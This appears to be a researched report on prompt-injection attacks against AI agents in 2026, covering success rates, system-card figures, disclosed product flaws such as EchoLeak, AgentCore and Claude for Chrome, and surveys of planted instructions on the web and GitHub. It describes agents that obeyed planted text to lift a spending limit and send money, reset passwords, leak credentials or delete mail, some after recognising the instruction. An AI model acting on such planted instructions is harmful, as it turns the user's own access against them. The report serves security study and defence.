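At the 0.5% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). At the 8.5% rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10 tries give about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰). If the attacker does not care whether the user notices, the rate against Opus 4.5 is closer to 2%, and 100 tries give about an 87% chance.

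The contest's results confirm that real attempts are not independent. When the researchers sent successful attacks to the same model again, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, these repeats would have worked about as rarely as any other attempt. Successes evidently cluster in certain attack texts, and also in certain scenarios, since no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37.

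When successful attacks cluster on certain targets, repeating an attack raises the chance of success less than the formula predicts. If one of 200 agents always obeyed emailed instructions from strangers and the others never did, the average success rate would be 0.5%, the same as Opus 4.5's in the contest. An attacker who sent each agent 100 emails would still hijack only one of them, or 0.5%, whereas the formula predicts 39%. The effect is smaller but still present whenever some targets are easier to hijack than others.

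Anthropic has measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. VentureBeat reported the results from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card of 5 February 2026, the document in which Anthropic published its tests of the model. When the model worked through a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Persistence therefore helped the attacker a great deal, but much less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. In that case, eight attempts would have been enough to reach the same level, and at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded.

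Participants in the contest showed little sign of learning from their failures, which could have let them do better than the formula. The number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so participants neither ran out of working attacks nor found the models much easier with practice. For a few models, successes came faster for a time, possibly because someone discovered a technique that others reused.

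Whether the outcomes of attacks are independent matters less when an attacker targets many people once each than when they target one person repeatedly. If a text works on 0.5% of agents, sending it to 10,000 of them will hijack 50 on average, even if the outcomes are linked. Links only make the number less predictable. When most recipients use the same model, one text may hijack no agents and a different text may hijack hundreds.

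### The agent that lifted its own spending limit

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, tested whether a planted instruction could get an agent past a safeguard that depends on human approval. To simulate this kind of mass mailing, the researchers used the same set of messages against every model, as a sender who knows nothing about the recipients would have to.

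Their main example was a product from the payments company Circle, which lets an AI agent spend cryptocurrency on its owner's behalf. The owner sets a daily limit, and changing it requires a one-time passcode that Circle emails to the owner. This works as long as only the owner reads that email. But personal agents usually have access to the inbox, because sorting email is one of the main things people want them for.

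The researchers set the spending limit at $10 and asked the agent to summarize the user's new emails, some of which came from the attacker. They tested 10 small to medium-sized models released between April and July 2026, with 50 runs each. Seven of the 10 removed the limit at least once, even though the developer's instructions told them to act only on the user's requests and never on anything a tool returned.

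Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the attacker tried to make the agent reset the user's Amazon password, and 5 of the 10 models did so at least once. That figure may be low, because the researchers stopped 23 of the 500 runs when they reached a CAPTCHA and counted them as failed attacks. In the other, a programming agent had instructions not to open a file of credentials, but seven models got the contents another way and published them where the attacker could read them.

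In most runs, the researchers stopped the agent once it had removed the limit or reset the password, to avoid repeatedly moving real money. They let one run of each kind, both using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, continue to the end. In one, the agent sent $1,000, a hundred times its original daily limit, to the address the attacker had specified. In the other, it bought a $500 camera for delivery to an address the attacker chose.

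The open-weight Qwen and DeepSeek models, which anyone can download, were the easiest to hijack. OpenAI's and Google's less advanced models also failed often, while their more advanced ones generally resisted better. No attack succeeded against a Claude model, which is a strong result, but 50 runs cannot establish immunity. A model that fails 5.8% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 50 independent runs without a failure. A single failure in 50 runs also doesn't show that a model is highly vulnerable, because a model that fails only 1.4% of the time has an even chance of failing at least once and so being among the seven that did.

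The PYMNTS article *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), citing a post by the research group, reports that nine out of ten models lifted the cap, but the paper itself reports seven.

Breckenridge and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound for targeted attacks, since an attacker who knew the victim's model could tailor the messages to it. However, they ran the wallet and shopping tests on a simple agent of their own, and a commercial agent might have other checks. The flaw in the safeguard still carries over to commercial products. A passcode only proves that somebody can read the inbox, so once an agent can read it too, the passcode no longer proves that a human approved anything. Circle responded by adding a warning to its documentation against giving agents access to email. The researchers would prefer to send approvals to a separate device that the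 agent cannot reach.

### The newest figures from the laboratories

Anthropic reports injection rates by setting in its system cards. The table gives figures from February and June 2026. The June figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm whose staff went through the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Date of card | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
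| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
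| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

In one test, Fable 5 obeyed attackers about a fifth as often as Opus 4.8. In the same June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection test but was otherwise "broadly comparable" to two earlier models. It scored between them on coding and computer use. Anthropic said that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new test.

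Google's models have also improved. In the rerun, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45% of the contest's attacks, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, followed 16%. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers assembled the collection. It included attacks that people had written for Gemini 2.5 Pro and had seen work, but nobody had yet had the chance to look for weaknesses specific to Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates were not measured on the models that lead the field in December 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and tested both for prompt injection. Its September card separates attacks by outside testers from Anthropic's own tests of coding, computer use and browsing, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the November card. But the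 0.41% rate covers only coding, on a model two versions old, so it is a poor guide to Fable 5.2 as a personal assistant. It is no guide to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, because those companies train their models in their own ways.

### Why the rates do not line up

In the coding rows of the table, the rate for Anthropic's models rose from 0% in February to 2.09% in June and then fell, but these figures do not establish that the models got worse and then recovered. The attacks, the scenarios and the method of counting may all have changed between the two cards, and any of these changes can move a rate more than a new model does.

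The contest illustrates this more clearly because the same researchers tested the same models twice. During the contest, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%. Afterwards, the researchers picked 2,679 attacks that had worked against at least one model and sent them to all the models. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were higher because the second test left out attempts that had failed against every model. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the most vulnerable model, since the attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% of the time against Nova 1 Premier.

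How often an attack worked also depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A company could therefore truthfully report an attack success rate near zero by testing a strong model with attacks developed on a weak one.

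The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Contest participants could try an attack, look at the response and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 attempts that went to the judges gives 12.8%, which is also a correct rate for the same three weeks.

Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts but in 35% of scenarios. The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% also depends on which was counted. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, protection was close to complete. But more than half of the scenarios could have failed at some point if 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked and the attempts were independent.

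Laboratories also decide whether filters are on, how long the model may reason and how much the attacker knows. In its September card, Anthropic says that it ran most of the tests itself and that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public rankings. Comparisons are safest when one team tests several models with the same attacks under the same conditions, as appears to be the case for Digital Applied's two coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Even then, the ranking applies only to the job tested. In the contest, screen work was safer than ordinary tool use on average across all models, but Opus 4.5 did worse at screen work, with 1.1% against 0.6% for tool use.

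## Demonstrations against products people use

The laboratory tests mostly measured models with some of their usual protection switched off. Security researchers also attack products as they are sold. When they find a weakness, they usually tell the maker privately and publish later, ideally after the maker has fixed it.

### EchoLeak and the office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by finding emails and documents from their organisation that seem relevant and adding them to the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the AI security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an ordinary email from an outsider could make Copilot leak that material. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack, which Aim called EchoLeak, could extract any data in Copilot's context and did not rely on the user doing anything in particular.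 Security specialists call this "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open an attachment or follow a link.

Copilot has strict rules about who may see which document, but EchoLeak got around them without the attacker logging in. The attacker's email made Copilot a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data".

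Microsoft confirmed the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The company finished the repair in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the repair on its own side. Microsoft also said that no attacker had obtained user data this way, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported. Because Microsoft runs the service, it can search the records better than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check its claim.

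Aim presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI product. Willison (2025), however, called it an extended variant of a data theft already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. EchoLeak became a landmark mainly because it affected a leading office product and the maker fully confirmed it.

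### A two-cent bank transfer

The Dutch bank bunq has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. When a customer asks about recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records, including the descriptions that senders attach to their payments. The security company Blue41 tested what a sender could do with such a description. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that after a transfer of €0.02, the assistant answered the customer's routine question with a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to confirm the customer's identity again.

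The assistant moved no money. The message was dangerous because it appeared in the bank's own app, which customers have little reason to distrust, unlike emails that claim to come from their bank. The assistant could also mention real transactions, which a phishing email from a stranger normally cannot.

The bank's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt but missed this one, because the text looked harmless by itself and became harmful only when the assistant used it in an answer. Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies, including showing the assistant fewer payment descriptions and restricting the links it could produce. They then confirmed that the bank's changes had resolved the problem, according to Vissers and Van hamme.

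That account comes from the finder, and a second version on Blue41's site calls the bank only "a leading European bank". Blue41 says the bank has more than 20 million customers, but only those who use the assistant could have seen such a message. The attack would also have worked only if the customer asked the assistant a suitable question and believed the reply. Using a payment to reach customers would also make it harder for a criminal to stay anonymous, since a transfer normally leaves a record of the sending account.

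### An agent in a logged-in browser

A browser agent can click and type in a browser where its user is already logged in to email, shops and work accounts. Anthropic released one, Claude for Chrome, as an invitation-only preview in August 2025 and published its own tests of the danger at the same time. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without added safeguards. In one, an email caused Claude to delete the user's messages. These figures appear in aggregoctt's *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a repost of a press article. Anthropic has since replaced the models tested several times, so the figures are only of historical interest.

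Two days before Anthropic launched its Claude for Chrome extension, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. He repeated that view in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) but credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

Outside researchers reported a more serious flaw, known as ShadowPrompt, on 26 December 2025. It let a website send Claude instructions as though the user had typed them, without the user clicking on anything. According to BeyondMachines, an attacker could have reached the user's email, documents and chat history. Anthropic released a fix in January 2026.

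ShadowPrompt combined a planted instruction with an ordinary software bug. The extension presented the website's text to the model as the user's, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have obeyed it. Anthropic therefore had to fix the extension, and a fix there could close this particular route completely.

### The forged click

A later flaw in Claude for Chrome looked much like prompt injection to the user but had a different cause. In late April 2026, the security firm LayerX showed that other browser extensions able to run on Claude's website could give Claude instructions. In one demonstration, CPO Magazine reports, Claude summarized the user's last five emails, sent them to an outside account and deleted the sent message. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, with wording it had written. Three of them involve reading the user's Gmail,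 latest Google document or calendar.

In July another firm, Manifold Security, published a way around part of that repair. A rival extension could still start any of the nine tasks by forging the user's click. The Hacker News (2026) places the bug "in the extension, not the model". The model received only Anthropic's own instructions and carried them out correctly. Manifold got the same result with each of the three Claude models it selected, and one of its researchers thought one added line of code would stop the forged clicks, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*.

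Manifold nevertheless classed the attack as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's list. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped it with three other July findings and argued that all four had the same underlying flaw. In each case someone did misuse an agent's access, but a model that never followed a planted instruction would have been just as exposed to the forged click. The attack should therefore not be counted as a prompt injection, and a remedy for prompt injection would not have prevented it.

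Some accounts also made the July flaw sound broader than it was. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) listed sending emails among the possible results, but that fits LayerX's earlier attack better than the July flaw's nine fixed tasks. The attacker needed a rogue extension on the user's computer, and by default Claude would ask the user to approve the task before it read anything.

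Manifold reported the vulnerability to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it as part of the problem LayerX had found. Anthropic said this earlier report would stay open until it had a complete fix, but it marked the internal report covering the fix as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found the vulnerable code still there. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July.

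### From one agent to all the others

Companies use Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to run AI agents they have built. On 8 October 2026, the research group of the security firm Zenity published an attack on the service called AgentCorruption. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *AgentCorruption* that anyone who could chat with a single public agent could go on to reach all the AgentCore agents in the same customer account and region (a group of Amazon data centres).

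The researchers built a simple agent from standard parts and used a chat message to get it to reveal its temporary credentials. Those credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers no longer needed the agent. Their access depended on the agent's role, Amazon's term for a set of permissions. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the region and let the researchers download other agents' source code, read private conversations, use agents that were never meant to be public and collect stored passwords for connected services.

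They could also alter other agents' memories so that those agents would keep following an outsider's directions. This may be the most worrying part, because stolen credentials of this kind expire within hours, but a false memory lasts until someone finds and removes it. Until then, employees would be talking to what looked like their company's usual assistant.

This attacker spoke to the agent directly, so the attack was not strictly an indirect prompt injection. It also differed from a typical jailbreak because it would harm the company that ran the agents and the users of its other agents. Zenity attacked its own agent, so the result shows what AgentCore permitted, but not how many customers had a public agent that would have disclosed its credentials.

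Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, learned of the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and of the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February it made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents. In April it closed Zenity's first report as "informative". When Zenity checked on 22 June, the default role had not changed. By 29 September AWS had removed the rights to use other agents, read private conversations and fetch stored secrets.

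AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". According to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026), AWS's documentation warns that anything running on an agent's virtual machine can obtain its credentials. It advises customers to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

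The documentation supports AWS's claim that the access to credentials was no secret. It is a weaker defence of the default role, because AWS recommended least privilege but supplied a role that did not follow it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had separately reported the broad default roles to AWS. AWS then added a warning that the roles were "designed for development and testing purposes" and that it did not recommend them for live use. A customer who missed the warning and put a test agent into service could have kept the broad permissions without choosing them.

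### The damage depends on the permissions

Different products are hard to compare because they use different models and face different attacks. It is more useful to compare the effects of one flaw under two sets of permissions. AgentCore allows two such comparisons, because AWS disclosed a separate flaw in August 2026 that let a logged-in user run an agent's tools without going through the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) states that the possible impact was limited to the tools the customer had configured. Claude for Chrome allows another comparison, because its user can choose whether Claude must ask before it acts.

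| Flaw | With narrow permissions | With broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore, Zenity's attack | The damage stays with one agent | The attacker reaches every AgentCore agent in the account and region |
| AgentCore, August 2026 flaw | The agent has no tools to misuse | The attacker can run the agent's tools |
| Claude for Chrome, forged click | The user must approve the task | Claude reads her mail without asking |

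The attacker's entry point and the model are the same in both columns. Manifold gave the forged click a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 when Claude had to ask first, and 9.6 when the user had told it to act without asking. However, Anthropic's experiment with approval requests suggests that many users would have clicked "yes".

Default settings matter especially because many customers never change them. Claude for Chrome had a safer default than Copilot or AgentCore. Copilot's default configuration left its users vulnerable to EchoLeak, and AgentCore's default role meant that an attacker who compromised one agent could compromise them all.

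An assistant can do harm that a list of its permissions doesn't show. The bunq assistant did harm in Blue41's test just by answering a question, because customers would believe what they read in the bank's app. Vissers and Van hamme add that the risk grows with the assistant's abilities, so the same weakness would be more serious in an assistant that could also change account settings or make payments.

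### Finders with something to sell

Many of the companies behind these outside reports sell protection against the danger they describe, so they have a reason to make it look large. Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, 23 days before AWS received its first report. In its account of the bunq case, Blue41 recommends monitoring how assistants behave, a service it offers. This does not make the findings false, and a firm that sells security for a product has good reason to study it closely, which few others have the time to do.

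The makers' statements help to separate the findings from the marketing. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak and rated it critical, so little doubt remains about it. Zenity and AWS agree that an AgentCore agent could obtain its own credentials, but disagree about whether this is a vulnerability. Unit 42's report and AWS's later warning also support Zenity's complaint about the default role. But Zenity went too far in claiming in its report's title that one prompt "collapsed the entire cloud security model". AWS pointed out that access to another customer's account requires explicit permission, and Zenity's attack spread only within one account. The bunq case has the weakest support of the three because the only evidence for it is the finder's own report.

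Companies have an interest in how they handle reports of flaws in their own products. A company that classes a report as "informative" avoids admitting a flaw, and it may close a report without changing anything. The best evidence in the Claude for Chrome case came from The Hacker News, which examined the code itself and had no product to defend in the dispute.

### What one success can prove

A successful demonstration proves that an attacker's text could cause a harmful result in one version of a product with particular settings. If a bank says its assistant cannot mislead customers, a single misleading message is enough to prove the bank wrong.

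A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack would work. Researchers choose the product, the settings and the timing, and they may fail many times before they have something to publish. Products in which they find nothing seldom make the news. The list of demonstrations may therefore grow because more people are looking for attacks, even if products are not getting worse.

A severity score reflects how easy a flaw would be to exploit and how serious the consequences could be, not whether criminals are using it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a high score, 9.3, but also said that no attacker had used it to obtain user data.

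An old demonstration also doesn't show that an attack still works. Microsoft closed the EchoLeak route in May 2025, bunq's repair passed a joint test according to Blue41, and AWS has narrowed the default role. A company deciding in December 2026 whether to use Copilot should not treat EchoLeak as a current vulnerability, but might reasonably treat it as a warning about this type of product, because Willison had seen similar thefts in a dozen others and each repair closed only the route that someone had reported.

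Publishing a demonstration can make an attack less likely by warning users and pressing a slow maker to fix the flaw, but it can also make one more likely by showing criminals where to look. In the case of the programming agent Cline, a real attack followed the disclosure.

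## What has been planted on the public web

Researchers who break into a product show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone else is attempting one. The public web is a good place to check, because anyone can publish text there for agents to read and anyone can search for it. Several teams searched it in 2026 and found thousands of planted instructions, most of them meant to make AI systems produce nonsense, praise a business or leave the page.

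### Google's search of the web archive

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, and described the work in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). The researchers first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. That search alone would mostly have turned up research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so they then used Google's model Gemini to assess what each suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the page around it. People checked the results.

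Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as a request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Other site owners wanted agents to leave, and one tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading.

A small number of texts were written to steal data, and several sites carried instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them on a large scale.

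Google repeated the search on several monthly copies of the archive and found 32% more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not give the counts, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend. A rise from 25 to 33 texts would be 32%, and a change that small could easily be chance.

Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. Google knew of planted instructions on social media but left them for a separate study. No public archive contains people's email, calendars or workplace chats, which make up most of what personal agents read.

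### How common they are

Google did not give a count, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) do in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 copy of the web, for 3,963 phrases. They then reviewed the 27,860 matches and found that 12,075 were real instructions to an AI system. These appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, and on 285 of the 24.8 million sites, or roughly one in 87,000.

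These figures are a minimum. The search could find only known phrases, mostly in English, and could not read text inside images.

The number of sites usually indicates how many people are planting instructions better than the number of pages does, because one site had the same instruction on 548 pages. Job boards and marketplaces are an exception, since many people post on them. About 81% of the instructions came from whoever ran the site, 18% from people who posted job advertisements or similar material on it, and 2% from users' comments.

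Many of the texts were also old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year before already contained a planted instruction. This sample favours long-lived texts, because it leaves out any that were removed before October 2025. Still, much of what they found predates the personal agents that now read people's mail, so the people who planted it are very unlikely to have written it for those agents.

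### What the writers wanted

The table covers all 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, including 3,312 that they found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. An instruction can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Planted instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
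| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of the planted text comes from a dispute between people who publish on the web and companies that collect their pages automatically. A site owner who asks a crawler for random numbers is trying to spoil the collected text. If a personal agent reads the same page, its user may get a useless summary, which is annoying but rarely serious.

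The first row includes 157 texts that tried to make a system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases. These and the 13 attempts at theft are serious, but together they make up only about 1% of the total.

Planted instructions are much more common where the writer expects an AI to read the text and has something to gain. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues that found them in about 1% of real résumés. That is about a thousand times the rate for web pages, though a résumé and a web page are different units. Job applicants know that software may screen them, and they can easily add a sentence. As more people let agents choose products or pay bills, sellers and fraudsters will have a similar reason to plant instructions.

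### What the security companies found

Three security companies published smaller collections of more alarming examples. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported on texts it had found in its telemetry, the data it gathers in the course of its work. About 29% were meant to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, 14% to destroy data, 10% to get past an automated content check and 6% to trigger an unauthorised payment. Unit 42 did not publish the total number of texts.

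Its share of dangerous aims is well above the share Khodayari and colleagues found, probably in part because the two groups searched different data. A security company's data likely contains more suspicious sites than a general archive of the web.

Unit 42 described 12 cases of instructions planted on web pages for AI agents. One page contained instructions to buy running shoes, another to make a donation and a third to pay $5,000. A spa wanted only favourable reviews, and the owner of a personal website wanted hiring software to rate him as extremely qualified. The most persistent author, who was selling "military glasses" through a scam advertisement, made 24 separate attempts on one page to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, which suggests the effort was serious.

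Unit 42 could rarely see whether a planted instruction had worked, so it graded severity by what the instruction was meant to do. An instruction to delete a database is rated "critical" even if no agent would obey it. Google saw similar instructions as experiments or pranks. The two descriptions are compatible, because Unit 42 was grading the possible damage and Google was judging how likely the instructions were to work.

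Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, was more pessimistic than Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026), Sewani used four common phrases to find live pages and described ten of them. The pages included requests for money, a secret key and the deletion of files. But one author wanted credit for his writing and irrelevant mentions of cows in the summary, and another wanted a poem instead of an answer. The request for a secret key also mentioned a flag, the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so that page may have been a puzzle.

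Shared wording across sites doesn't prove coordination, because people who copy a popular joke would produce the same pattern. Sewani noticed shared wording on several sites and took it as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their texts, but they saw no evidence of coordination.

The best evidence of organised fraud is in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July, which describes two schemes. In the one that asked for payment, a page posing as documentation for a piece of Python software told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, payable by card or cryptocurrency. One GitHub account linked to ten such sites on different subjects. The other scheme imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get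 AI systems to recommend the imitation as the real site.

The three collections overlap, so adding them together would overstate the number of attackers. Unit 42's running-shoe site is one of the ten that Zscaler linked to the payment scheme, and the site with the $5,000 request appears in both Unit 42's report and Forcepoint's.

### Why an attempt is not a success

A planted instruction does harm only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, the agent has the necessary tools and permissions, and no safeguard stops the action. A survey of web pages can show only that somebody wrote the instruction. Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement working on an ad-checking agent in actual use.

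Zscaler tested the schemes it had found on its own agent, which could make simulated payments without a spending limit. Four of 26 models paid on the $3 page. One model accepted the DeBank imitation as genuine when shown it alongside other web pages, and a different model did so when shown it alone. None did when the agent also had the real site for comparison. Zscaler called these results "measurable real-world impact", but the tests involved only its own agents and no real money.

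The scheme's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the price on the page, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier frauds. Even a payment of the right amount would not have proved that an agent had been deceived, because the page's request for payment was also addressed to human developers.

Such distinctions are easily lost when people retell the findings. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the two schemes caused financial losses. Zscaler reported no such losses. Anyone who counted incidents from that summary would count a laboratory test as a theft.

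In a broader test, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 of the texts from their survey and had 13 models summarize the pages that contained them, in four formats, for 5,200 summaries in total. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 summaries, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for proprietary commercial models. In six cases, the model recognised the planted instruction, and sometimes warned the user about it, but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the worst possible result was a bad summary.

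Even a low success rate can produce many victims if enough agents read the text. None of these surveys measured how many agents visited the pages, so they cannot show that the attempts failed. The known victims were found in other ways, such as through companies' own investigations.

### Aimed at programmers' agents

More skilful attempts appeared on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with an account can report a bug there, and many projects use agents to read and sort the reports. Some of those agents have access to passwords or can run commands. An attacker on GitHub often knows which agent will read his text, while the owner of a web page has to guess.

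Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that a human reader would not see. They confirmed 2,281 texts meant for AI systems. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. The search excluded visible text, so there may have been more.

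Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets, usually credentials. Another 16 were meant to make the agent do something else for the attacker, such as secretly give a player of a small online game a million points. The other eight were meant to falsify the agent's verdict so that it would let through a report it was supposed to screen.

More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, which took far more effort than asking every crawler for random numbers. Nine used the names of the agent's own tools or settings, which means the attacker had studied how the project worked. Nineteen targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

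Some of the people who planted these attacks may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a test worked, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted such cases as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and because they cannot tell whether a researcher or a thief planted the attack.

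They then gave all 43 attacks to five models with simulated tools. Four models followed none of them, while OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna followed 8, or 19%. A project might well choose a model like this to read every new bug report because it is cheap to run. The researchers allowed each model only one response and wrote their own instructions for it, so the 19% is not an estimate of how often the original attacks worked.

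Their work also shows how much a count can depend on human review. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 of the candidates as attacks, but people confirmed only 32 of those. The other 11 confirmed attacks were among texts that the classifier had put in a different category. Relying on the classifier alone would have given a count more than 20 times too high.

### When a cloud company did it

In December 2026, a developer's AI agent received planted instructions from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider that the developer already used and trusted. The agent had been using the company's program for managing cloud services by typed commands for about an hour when ordinary requests began to fail. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the error messages contained instructions for the agent.

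They told the agent to send back the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address and the location of the project's code. They also asked what it was working on, what instructions it had received and which tools it could use. The developer noted that his requests needed none of this. He supplied nothing, and there is no sign that anyone else's agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

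The company acknowledged the practice on 2 December. It said that frequent requests from an agent had set off a control meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that it would have used the data only for security. It promised to take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse, and to stop sending them as prompts. Frequent requests do not explain why the developer could get the same response with a single request. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have had a lasting effect on his account or setup, but nobody has confirmed this.

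Alibaba Cloud's stated motive resembles that of the many site owners who plant text to expose AI visitors, but the company asked for much more than proof that the visitor was a machine. The request reached the developer through the official service, so keeping his agent on trusted sites would not have helped him. A survey of public pages could not have found the text, because the company sent it only in reply to certain customers' requests.

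### Whether the attacks will improve

The evidence up to the autumn of 2026 mostly supports the sceptics. People had planted thousands of instructions, but few wanted to steal anything and even fewer showed much skill. Google accepts this description of the past but disputes that it will last, arguing that agents have become more valuable targets because they can do more, and that AI has made attacks cheaper to prepare.

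The disagreement is easier to see as a sum. An attack makes money if

n × p × v > c,

where n is the number of agents that read the text, p the share that obey it, v the attacker's gain from each success and c the cost of the attack. Google expects v to rise and c to fall. The launch of personal agents for millions of people should also raise n. Sceptics can reply that p is falling, since newer models generally resist these attacks better than their predecessors.

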